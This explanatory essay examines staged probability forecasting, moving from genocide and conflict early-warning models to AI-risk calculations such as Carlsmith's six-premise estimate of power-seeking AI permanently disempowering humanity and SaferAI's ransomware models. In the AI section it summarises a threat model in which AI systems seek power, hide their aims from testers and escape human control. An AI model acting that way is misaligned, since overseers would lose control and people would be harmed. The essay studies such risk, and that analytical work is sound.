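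Good evidence about current AI systems would only partly make up for an uncertain base rate. Suppose researchers found a warning sign that multiplied the odds by 4.5, as a flag from the 2010 model does. An analyst who began with 1.4% would then estimate 6%, and one who began with 33% would estimate 69%.

### Does any reference class fit?

A reference class is the group of cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Some analysts want to start from historical frequencies even for AI risk, while others say that no reference class fits.

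The argument for using historical frequencies is that people overestimate dramatic events when they reason only from a plausible story. A country expert who ignored the 1.9% base rate could easily conclude that the chance of civil war was 50%. Many earlier technologies also prompted fears of global disaster, and none has ended civilisation. On this view, an analyst should start with a low figure and raise it only for specific reasons.

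Critics reply that the choice of reference class determines the estimate. The risk looks very low if AI is grouped with electricity and aviation, but high if it is grouped with cases in which a more capable species spread into the territory of a less capable one, because humans have driven many species to extinction. Both comparisons have some merit, and there are no past AI catastrophes to show which predicts better.

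The critics also object that the trials are not alike. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with age. Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The rule counts each year survived as evidence that the person will survive the next, and it ignores ageing. AI systems are likewise changing, becoming more capable each year, so the quiet years up to now are mostly evidence about weaker systems.

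Defenders of historical frequencies can answer that a forecaster who rejects every reference class still needs a base rate. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% has implicitly chosen one. King and Zeng showed that the task force's forecasts were several times too high, but nobody could find such an error in the 10% figure without a comparison group.

Instability researchers can settle disputes over reference classes with data. They can compare a factional partial democracy with others of its type instead of with all countries, then check against later onsets of instability whether this improves the forecasts. For AI, the critics are right that no single historical frequency deserves much confidence. But the record still provides some evidence about systems similar to those already in use, and an analyst can allow for both points by estimating how likely it is that the record applies.

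*Probing the Improbable* (2008) provides a way to do this. It argues that a very low risk estimate is only the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A is that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

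The same formula applies to a reference class. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk of 0.1% a year from the history of earlier technologies, is 80% confident that this history applies to AI, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The total is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. Further historical research that cut the 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% and the 5%, which are both judgments.

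## Did splitting a forecast into stages make it more accurate?

Splitting a forecast has rarely made predictions of new crises more accurate. Separate models for each type of crisis did no better than one model for all types. Staged models of mass killing have not been clearly more accurate than direct ones, although there are too few known cases to detect small differences. Stages helped most in forecasts of monthly battle deaths, where there were thousands of past cases to train each stage on.

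### Splitting by type of event

Splitting a forecast by type means building separate models for events such as civil wars and adverse regime changes. Splitting it by stage means estimating whether a crisis begins, then whether it leads to something worse. Only the stage probabilities should be multiplied. Types are alternative routes to the same outcome, so their probabilities should be added, with any overlap subtracted.

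Bowlsby and colleagues wrote that several generations of instability research, including the four-variable model of Goldstone and colleagues, had found no gain in accuracy from separating types of instability.

The small number of events explains much of this. A model of civil war alone can fit the causes of civil war more closely, but it has fewer onsets to learn from. Halving the number of onsets makes each estimated weight about 40% less certain, so separate models are worthwhile only if the causes differ enough to make up for that. The problem is worse for mass killing. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned?* describes a list of 35 cases, of which 25 were killings of political groups only (politicides) and seven were a mixture of politicide and genocide. The other three were purely genocides (Burma in 1978, Bosnia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994), which is too few to estimate a useful model.

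Other forecasters have had similar results. Since 2017 the Early Warning Project has trained a single model on mass killings by states and by other groups, even though its data on killings by other groups begin only in 1989. Mittermaier and colleagues found that a set of regional models did slightly worse than one model trained on all of Africa and the Middle East.

### Genocide within a crisis

The best-known staged forecast covers only the second stage. In 1998 the CIA commissioned a study of genocide warning in response to an initiative by President Clinton. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, took 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and asked what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or politicide from the rest. (Below, "genocide" covers both.)

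Looking only at countries in crisis makes sense because nearly all genocides begin during a crisis. According to Hazlett, the only exception in the data was Syria in 1981. Harff still counted it as a crisis, arguing that a revolutionary war was under way but was too small to meet the task force's threshold. Her decision is defensible, but an analyst who broadens the definition of the first stage whenever an event occurs without it will never discover that the stage can be skipped.

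Harff's model had six risk factors: recent political upheaval, an earlier genocide, an exclusionary ideology among the rulers, a ruling elite drawn from one ethnic group, autocracy, and little foreign trade. It classified 74% of crises correctly, barely more than the 72% a forecaster would get right by never predicting genocide. But accuracy understates what the model achieved, because the crises it flagged were nearly twice as likely as the average crisis to lead to genocide. By Hazlett's count, it flagged about 51 crises at Harff's cut-off of 25%, and 26 of them led to genocide.

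The harder question is what the model's probabilities meant. Harff's article describes them in one place as the chance that a crisis leads to genocide, and in another as the chance that genocide begins within a year. Hazlett showed that they were neither, because of the years from which the data came:

- For a crisis that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing began, which could be many years into the crisis.
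- For a crisis that did not, she used data from a single year near its start.

Harff would have needed data from the start of every crisis to estimate the risk per crisis, because an analyst watching a live crisis cannot know which year will be the last before a genocide. She would have needed a random sample of all the quiet crisis years, including those in crises that later led to genocide, to estimate the risk per year. Iraq's crisis began in 1980 and its genocide in 1988, so a model of annual risk has to account for why no genocide began in the years between. Harff's model did not have to do this, so it looked more accurate than it would have been in use.

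The probabilities were also far too high if read as annual risks. The 35 genocides began over more than 1,000 country-years of crisis, so less than 3.5% of crisis years were followed by one. In Harff's data the share was 35 out of 126, or 28%, eight times as high. The usual correction for a sample with too many events would not have fixed this, because Harff had not chosen the years not followed by genocide at random.

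Hazlett corrected the timing by using data from the year before each crisis began, which left 124 crises, 33 of them with a genocide. The model still worked, with 77% accuracy at the same cut-off, but two of the six warning signs, an earlier genocide and an ethnically based elite, no longer helped predict genocide. By then, a high-level American task force on genocide prevention had cited the six signs, and advocacy groups had used them to draw up watch lists.

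### Carrying the error through a multiplication

Suppose an analyst wants the annual risk of genocide in an average country. Hazlett estimates that about 10% of country-years fall within a crisis, and the task force's base rate for new crises was 1.9% a year. Combined with the two versions of the second stage, these give four possible products:

| First stage | Second stage | Product | What it estimates |
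|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis is under way: 10% | Genocide begins in a given crisis year: 3.5% | 0.35% | Annual risk of genocide |
| A new crisis begins: 1.9% | The crisis leads to genocide at some point: 28% | 0.53% | Chance that a crisis begins this year and eventually leads to genocide |
| A crisis is under way: 10% | The crisis leads to genocide at some point: 28% | 2.8% | Nothing useful |
| A new crisis begins: 1.9% | Genocide begins in a given crisis year: 3.5% | 0.07% | Roughly, the risk from the first year of new crises only |

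The first two products are sound and roughly match the record, in which genocides began in about 0.4% to 0.5% of country-years. The third is an easy mistake to make with Harff's probabilities. It would imply about four new genocides a year in a world of 150 countries, but *Genocide Forecasting for Early Warning* (Goldsmith, 2016) lists 44 in the 61 years from 1955 to 2015. The fourth product is too low because it leaves out every genocide that begins later in a crisis.

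Each number in the table is a fair estimate of some quantity, so checking the stages one at a time would not reveal the error. An analyst of AI risk could make the same mistake by estimating one stage over the next ten years and the following stage with no time limit.

The choice of period can reverse the effect of a risk factor. Hazlett built one model of the risk per crisis and another of the risk per year. Crises that began with a war were more likely to lead to genocide at some point, but genocide was less likely to begin in any one year of war than in a crisis year without war. Both results can be true because wars prolong crises, which spreads the risk over more years. On average, a crisis was 12 years old in the years with a war and a few months old in the years without one.

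Hazlett also found that the second-stage probability, the chance that genocide would begin in a given crisis year, fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to under 0.5% in the 2000s, with other factors held at their averages. In 2005, an analyst who multiplied by the long-run average would have overestimated the risk of genocide several times over, even with a perfect forecast of which countries would be in crisis.

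New cases were of little use for testing the models. Eighteen crises began after the period Harff had studied, and none led to a genocide in the data. Hazlett's model predicted 1.1 genocides among them, and the corrected Harff model predicted 1.4. Even if the models were right, the chance of seeing none would have been roughly one in three for Hazlett's and one in four for Harff's. A genocide did begin in Darfur in 2003, but Sudan's crisis dated from 1983 and had already included one. The models could not count a second because they treated each crisis as a single case with a yes-or-no outcome.

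### Feeding one forecast into another

A forecaster can use two stages without multiplying their probabilities. In *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide* (2013), Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues first estimated the probability that each country would be unstable in a given year. They then entered that probability into a second model, along with other inputs such as elections, assassinations and past genocides. The second model estimated the risk of genocide in every country, whether or not it was in crisis.

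They trained the model on 1974–1987 and tested it on 1988–2003. It correctly classified 90.9% of onsets, or ten of 11, and 79.2% of the country-years without one. But it gave a warning whenever the estimated risk exceeded a cut-off of less than 0.08%, and it produced 432 false positives, about 43 for every onset it caught. Its ranking of countries was more impressive. Six of the 11 onsets occurred in countries that the model ranked in the top 5% for risk that year. Random guessing would have placed about one onset in 20 there.

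Goldsmith's figures for the 11 onsets also show how much the first stage contributed:

| Onset | In crisis the year before? | Stage-one probability of instability | Place in that year's risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan 2003 | Yes | 99% | Top 1.5% |
| DR Congo 1997 | Yes | 99% | Top 2.1% |
| Rwanda 1994 | Yes | 91% | Top 2.6% |
| Burundi 1988 | No | 1% | Top 3.3% |
| Angola 1998 | Yes | 99% | Top 3.5% |
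| Iraq 1988 | Yes | 98% | Top 5.0% |
| Somalia 1988 | No | 4% | Top 13.2% |
| Burundi 1993 | Yes | 91% | Top 26.7% |
| Sri Lanka 1989 | Yes | 99% | Top 40.0% |
| Yugoslavia 1998 | No | 2% | Top 42.3% |
| Bosnia 1992 | No | Under 1% | Top 42.6% |

The first stage gave a probability of at least 91% to every country that was already in crisis and at most 4% to every country that was not. In these cases, it added almost no information beyond whether a country was already in crisis, and it did not predict any of the four new crises.

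Those failures would have hurt the forecasts much more if the model had strictly multiplied its probabilities. Burundi in 1988 had a stage-one probability of 1%. To rank equally with a country at 99%, it would have needed a second-stage probability 99 times that country's. The model placed Burundi near the top anyway because other inputs, such as an earlier genocide there, could outweigh the low forecast of instability. The model missed only one onset, Yugoslavia in 1998, the year fighting broke out in Kosovo.

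Goldsmith reports an AUC of 0.89 for this model and 0.75 for Harff's. The two models also used different variables, so the gap doesn't measure what the second stage added.

The team's later record also does not show whether splitting a forecast into stages made it more accurate. Goldsmith and Butcher's *Genocide Forecasting* assesses a list of the 15 countries most at risk in 2011–2015. By the task force's definition, two onsets occurred in that period, one in the Central African Republic, which was first on the list, and one in Iraq, which was not on it. But the forecasts came from a different kind of statistical model, and the team's published equation for 2016–2020 has only one stage, in which current instability is an ordinary variable.

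Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their lists with Harff and Ted Gurr's, which for 2011 included only countries already in crisis. Over three years, United Nations officials issued genocide-related warnings about eight of the 45 entries on Goldsmith and Butcher's lists and seven of the 57 on Harff and Gurr's. That difference is far too small to favour either approach.

### Three models and their average

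The Early Warning Project initially forecast mass killing with three models, two of which used forecasts of earlier stages. Ulfelder published the code for all three in *Early Warning Project Statistical Risk Assessments* and explained that he had specified them in advance to represent existing theories. This avoided the long search for variables that had made the 2010 instability model hard to test fairly.

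One model combined Harff's risk factors with a forecast of political instability. A second, the "elite threat" model, used only forecasts of civil war and coup attempts, on the theory that rulers kill when they fear losing power. The third was a random forest that used the variables behind the other two models and a few more.

In the first two models, Ulfelder entered the logarithm of each earlier forecast into a logistic regression. With a single such input, p, the result is

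odds of mass killing = eᵃ × pᵇ,

where the data determine a and b. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal. If b is 1, this is ordinary multiplication, and doubling the chance of instability doubles the risk of mass killing. If b is 0.5, the chance of instability has to quadruple to double the risk, and if b is 0 the first stage has no effect. The model can thus learn from past cases how much weight an earlier stage deserves. With b at 0.5, the 99-fold handicap in the Burundi example would shrink to about tenfold.

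The elite threat model multiplies the risk of a coup by the risk of civil war, which fits its theory less well. A coup threat alone could provoke a killing, but when the two risks are multiplied, a very low risk of civil war lowers the estimate even if a coup is likely.

In Ulfelder's 2014 comparison, the two models with staged inputs had average AUCs in the high 0.70s, and the random forest's was in the low 0.80s. An average of all three forecasts did slightly better than the forest alone. The forest's lead may be partly an artefact, because Ulfelder divided the cases at random, so the forest could learn from the same countries in neighbouring years, and because he used the same kind of cross-validation to tune the forest and to score it. Even if the lead is real, it does not show that the stages did any harm, because the forest also had extra variables and could find more complicated patterns.

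The first live cases were encouraging. According to The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), the statistical forecasts had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says that only the random forest, and neither theory-based model, had picked out Egypt in 2013, and that this raised the average enough for Egypt to stand out. The project's staff warned against reading much into so few events.

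In 2017 the project replaced all three models with one direct model. This is a logistic regression that starts with more than 30 variables and uses elastic-net regularisation, which shrinks the weights and can drop variables that contribute little. In the project's tests, its accuracy compared well with the alternatives, including an average of several models, and its results were easier to interpret. The new model still takes account of the earlier stages, but it uses facts about a country, including recent coup attempts and battle deaths, instead of forecasts. The project changed its data, its definition of the event and the forecast period at the same time, so the old and new risk estimates are not comparable.

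### Stages in forecasts of battle deaths

None of the studies of mass killing compares a staged model with a direct one that uses the same variables and statistical method. The closest comparison comes from forecasts of how many people will die in fighting each month.

A hurdle model, the kind the Munich team used, splits this forecast into the chance of any deaths and the expected number of deaths if there are any. If a country has a 20% chance of deaths and an expected toll of 50 when deaths occur, the forecast is 0.2 × 50, or 10 deaths. The split suits the data because 87.5% of country-months have no deaths, while a few have thousands. The factors that start a conflict may also differ from those that make it deadly.

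ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) reports errors for dozens of models, some of which differ only in whether they include a hurdle. The table shows models that use the same set of about 40 variables. Errors are measured on a logarithmic scale and then squared, so lower is better. XGBoost and LightGBM are machine-learning methods that build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

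| Model | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, direct | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| XGBoost, hurdle | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| LightGBM, direct | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| LightGBM, hurdle | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Average of all the project's models | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The hurdle helped in all these comparisons. Across all the variable sets with a clean comparison for these two methods, the hurdle version had the lower error in 34 of 40 cases. This excludes two sets for which the report lists identical scores for XGBoost and a random forest. The 40 cases share the same test years, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent trials, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

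At four of the five forecast lengths in the report, however, the best single model was a direct one that used a different method or different variables. The simple average of all the models beat each of them at all five lengths.

These models had far more data than any model of genocide. Between 1990 and 2020 there were about 8,700 country-months with battle deaths, so even the second stage had thousands of examples, compared with 35 in Harff's second stage. An AI risk model has no past catastrophes from which to estimate its final stage.

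Markov models use more than two stages. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) puts each country into one of four states according to whether it had deaths this month and last month: peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. A country at peace can only stay there or escalate, and each of the other states can also lead to only two states. The model estimates the chance of each move, simulates many paths month by month, and draws a number of deaths for each month of escalation or war. If the chance of moving from peace to escalation were 5%, and from escalation to war 60%, about 3% of the simulated paths that start at peace would reach war in two months.

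In the second VIEWS competition's tests on 2018–2023, this model had the second-best CRPS among the entries, 45.9 against 49.4 for the strongest baseline. It also had the best score on a measure that penalises giving a low probability to what then happens. Two other entries from the same team had a worse CRPS than that baseline, one slightly and one clearly, so the team's approach did not guarantee a good result. But for months that were still in the future when the teams submitted their forecasts, PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a baseline built from past conflict was ahead of every entry, with the Markov model close behind.

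A first stage does the most damage when it gives only a yes or no. *ShapeFinder*, the entry with the best CRPS in the 2018–2023 tests, looks for past conflicts whose course resembles the present one. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a later version that makes forecasts only for zones that had deaths in the previous 12 months. These zones account for most future deaths, but this version cannot predict the roughly 10% that come from new outbreaks. A general model trained to minimise its error is also unlikely to predict those outbreaks, because they are so rare and a false alarm adds a lot to the error. The study therefore suggests scoring forecasts separately for quiet zones, with a large reward for predicting an onset.

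### What stages offer besides accuracy

Splitting a forecast into stages can show where it went wrong. Goldsmith's figures show that the model failed to forecast instability in Bosnia, while in Sri Lanka it forecast instability but still ranked the risk of genocide low. A single probability for each country would not have separated these two errors. Correcting the first requires better forecasts of crises, and correcting the second requires better information about what governments do during them.

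They also save work, because only about a tenth of country-years fall within a crisis, and researchers who study just those years have far less data to collect. This matters for factors such as a ruling elite's ideology, which someone has to judge country by country.

The first stage of a hurdle model also keeps a small risk of heavy fighting visible. In the Munich team's method, as Hegre and colleagues describe it, the chance of any deaths sets the share of simulated outcomes that are above zero. If that chance is 3%, 30 of 1,000 outcomes come from the second stage and show how bad the fighting might be. The other 970 are zeros.

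A model restricted to countries in crisis can't produce a forecast until a crisis begins, which limits its use for early warning. Hazlett notes that researchers may need a year or more to decide that events in a country qualify as a crisis. In the Rwandan genocide, most victims died within about 100 days.

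## How are AI catastrophe probabilities built by multiplication?

The best-known calculation of this kind multiplies the probabilities of six stages to reach a risk of about 5% that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Superforecasters who considered the same stages put the risk at 1%. The two estimates differ only because of the last three stages, where there is least evidence. Nobody fitted any of these numbers to data. Newer models of AI-enabled cybercrime also use multiplication, but researchers can compare parts of them with records of real attacks.

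### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what they could do with power over people).

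Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all six have the same deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
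| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. It draws on expert opinion and on research at his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but he does not argue for it in the report and encourages readers to substitute their own. The second reflects his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will help with many tasks people want AI to do. He assigned the remaining 20% mostly to the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead.

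He was less sure how to think about the third premise. Developers train AI systems to do well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so unintended power-seeking could be hard to remove. But he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and he thought only systems with a particular set of incentives would hide their aims from testers.

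The fourth probability is higher because it is conditional on the third premise. If dangerous systems are easier to build and still tempting to use, Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to deploy them and others to feel pressure to follow. The main reasons for doubt are that smaller accidents might prompt a response first, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On the fifth premise, he reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the loss of all human power, but that a world that let it happen would already be in serious trouble. He wrote that he had not thought very much about the sixth.

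Carlsmith describes the result as unstable. His low-end and high-end values for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also regards the product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

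As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is again about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the probabilities of the six premises unchanged, so readers cannot tell which judgments had changed. Raising the first, second, fourth or sixth premise alone to 100% would give at most 7.9%. He must therefore have become much more pessimistic about the third or fifth premise, changed several at once, or added more probability for routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

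### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of its premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and revise their answers. Some other superforecasters joined at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final update and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Because the group had changed, a difference between the early and late medians would not show that discussion had changed anyone's mind.

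| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 1.5 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.04 |

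The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. After the fourth premise the products are 10% and 14%, so both sides thought AI had roughly a one in eight chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster through power-seeking. But Carlsmith's probability that such a disaster would end with humanity losing power was eight times the superforecasters'. The sixth premise widens the gap by another factor of more than two, though it is largely a question of values, on which a record of accurate predictions gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' answer.

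The superforecasters put the probability of all six premises together at 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. A gap like this can arise even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. In a made-up example, three people estimate the probabilities of two stages. Ana says 10% and 90%, Ben says 90% and 10%, and Cai says 20% for both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each stage is 20%, the same as Cai's estimate, so multiplying the medians gives 4%, the lowest of the three products.

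The same thing would have happened among the superforecasters if those who doubted one premise tended to be confident about another. Some of them may also have given an overall figure higher than the product of their own answers. The medians alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

A third figure seems inconsistent with these two because it comes from a different question. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) That question allows 130 more years and does not require Carlsmith's six premises. It also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which the superforecasters thought only 40% likely, so the 6% contributes only about 2.4% to the total risk. The later deadline could easily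 explain the remaining difference between 2.4% and 1%.

By contrast, the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 1% is a real disagreement, because both figures cover the same premises and deadline. Carlsmith did not move far towards the lower figure because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust them on questions decades ahead, for which nobody has much of a track record.

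The estimates of the first premise are several years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. But even raising the probability of that premise alone to 100% would bring Carlsmith's product to only 7.9% and the product of the superforecasters' medians to only 0.26%.

### What changes when a stage has a distribution

All these calculations use one number per stage. Bates, who has a background in health economics, instead used a spread of values for each stage in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates first searched online forums for step-by-step models of AI catastrophe with probabilities attached and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that kept essentially the same stages, so the models' agreement on structure is not evidence that the structure is right.

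Bates then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions were conditional on AGI being invented and had no deadline. The survey also added a stage to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI system to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%. Experts and non-experts differed most on whether an AI system that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. The average was 76% among the experts and 57% for the whole sample. Carlsmith and the superforecasters are also furthest apart on this stage.

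Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times to get a distribution. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these runs and 50% or more in about 5%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. This kind of average uses logarithms, so very low values pull it down strongly.

A simple example shows how the same survey can give both 18.7% and 1.6%. Suppose each of six stages is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. Each stage averages 60%, and six stages at 60% multiply to 4.7%, which is also the average over all combinations. But the most common combination has three low values and three high ones, which multiply to 2.0%. About two-thirds of the combinations give 2.0% or less, while one in 64 gives 53%.

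Replacing each mean with a distribution therefore leaves the average risk unchanged if the stages are independent. But it lowers the typical risk, because a low probability at one stage makes the whole product small, however high the others are.

The average is the right figure for the chance of the event itself. If a coin toss decides whether a danger has a 1% or a 39% chance of occurring, the overall chance is 20%, even though neither case has a risk of 20%. So if each of Bates's runs is equally likely to be correct, the chance of catastrophe is about 18.7%. The geometric mean is easier to justify as a way to combine the opinions of people who disagree, but most of the 5,000 runs mix answers from several respondents and may not match anyone's opinion.

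Mixing respondents also removes any tendency for people who worry about one stage to worry about the others. If respondents had such a tendency, averaging each person's own product would give more than 18.7%. The higher direct average of 23.2% fits this explanation, but it also fits the claim that multiplication biases estimates downwards.

Bates's practical advice still holds despite these objections. If the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, research that shows which is closer to the truth is more useful than a slightly better estimate of the average.

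### Newer models of specific harms

Since 2025, several researchers have multiplied probabilities to estimate narrower dangers, especially cybercrime. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts translated scores on a test of AI hacking ability into estimates of one factor in a risk model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends setting limits on acceptable risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it.

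*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method and reviews other attempts. Righetti and Halstead, for instance, estimated how much the chance of a terrorist-made epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make dangerous viruses. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a formula that multiplies the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. They use broad bands for likelihood instead of exact probabilities.

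The most detailed example comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers first estimate these factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help, then ask how AI would change them.

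### One ransomware model, stage by stage

One of the nine models covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in software connected to the internet. The gangs steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th–95th percentile | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
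| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 | Reported size of ransomware networks, reduced by four assumed or surveyed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Working hours, past successes and the income a gang needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – | Nine stages, described below |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 | Surveys of victims and payment data |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million | Surveys of victims |

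Multiplying 10 gangs by 200 attempts, 6.4% and about $0.8 million gives $102 million of damage a year.

Even the number of gangs is calculated by multiplication. Murray and colleagues began with an estimate of 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger group. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs targeted companies of the right size. They then multiplied by survey figures for the share that use both theft and encryption (40%) and the share that break in through software flaws (29%), which leaves roughly ten gangs.

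The success rate comes from the stages of an attack. The gang must get in (60%), run its malicious code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), explore the network (85%), spread through it (65%), collect valuable data (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%), send the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%). The product is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064.

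The researchers estimated these nine numbers by judgment from related facts, not from measured success rates. For running malicious code, they considered how fast gangs now work and a report that about half of companies had modern detection software. They chose 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the complete model.

The number of attempts shows how easily such judgments can go wrong. The ransomware group LockBit had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. From this and similar figures, Murray and colleagues estimated three or four successes per person, which would be about 35 for a gang of ten. But elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole gang, which would make LockBit's figure only about three successes per gang. Their final numbers imply 13 a year (200 attempts at 6.4%), which matches neither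 estimate.

### How the model handles dependence

Murray and colleagues ask for the probability that an attacker passes each stage, given that the attacker has passed the previous one. Conditioning on the previous stage alone is enough if an attacker can reach a stage only by passing all the earlier ones. They leave out a separate stage for avoiding detection because that difficulty already lowers the chance of success at other stages, so a separate stage would count it twice. They also link the estimates to the AI system's test scores, since a more capable system could help with several stages at once.

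The model still leaves out some dependence between stages because it treats each one as a complete success or failure. A clumsy break-in, for example, can succeed but leave traces that make the gang easier to catch later.

The researchers estimate the uncertainty in the total by simulating the model many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. In each run, they take all the factors from the same expert, whereas Bates's method could combine one person's optimism about the first stage with another's pessimism about the second.

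### What AI adds to the estimate

The researchers measured AI ability with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for AI systems able to solve progressively harder tasks, discussed their answers and revised them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates per round. The other eight models would have needed thousands more, so the researchers generated those by using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

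On the ransomware model, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected AI to increase damage by much more, in some cases more than ten times as much, and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

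The simulated experts' estimates put annual damage with the best AI systems of October 2025 between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. They also show the effect that Bates described. Multiplying the most likely value for each of the nine stages gives a success rate of about 11%, but the most likely overall success rate in the simulation was 1.6%. The researchers' $102 million estimate without AI is a product of best guesses, so it is not directly comparable with the simulated results.

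In seven of the nine models, AI raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to lower it. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the simulated experts' assumption that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the apparent fall was also statistical, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

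### What could be checked

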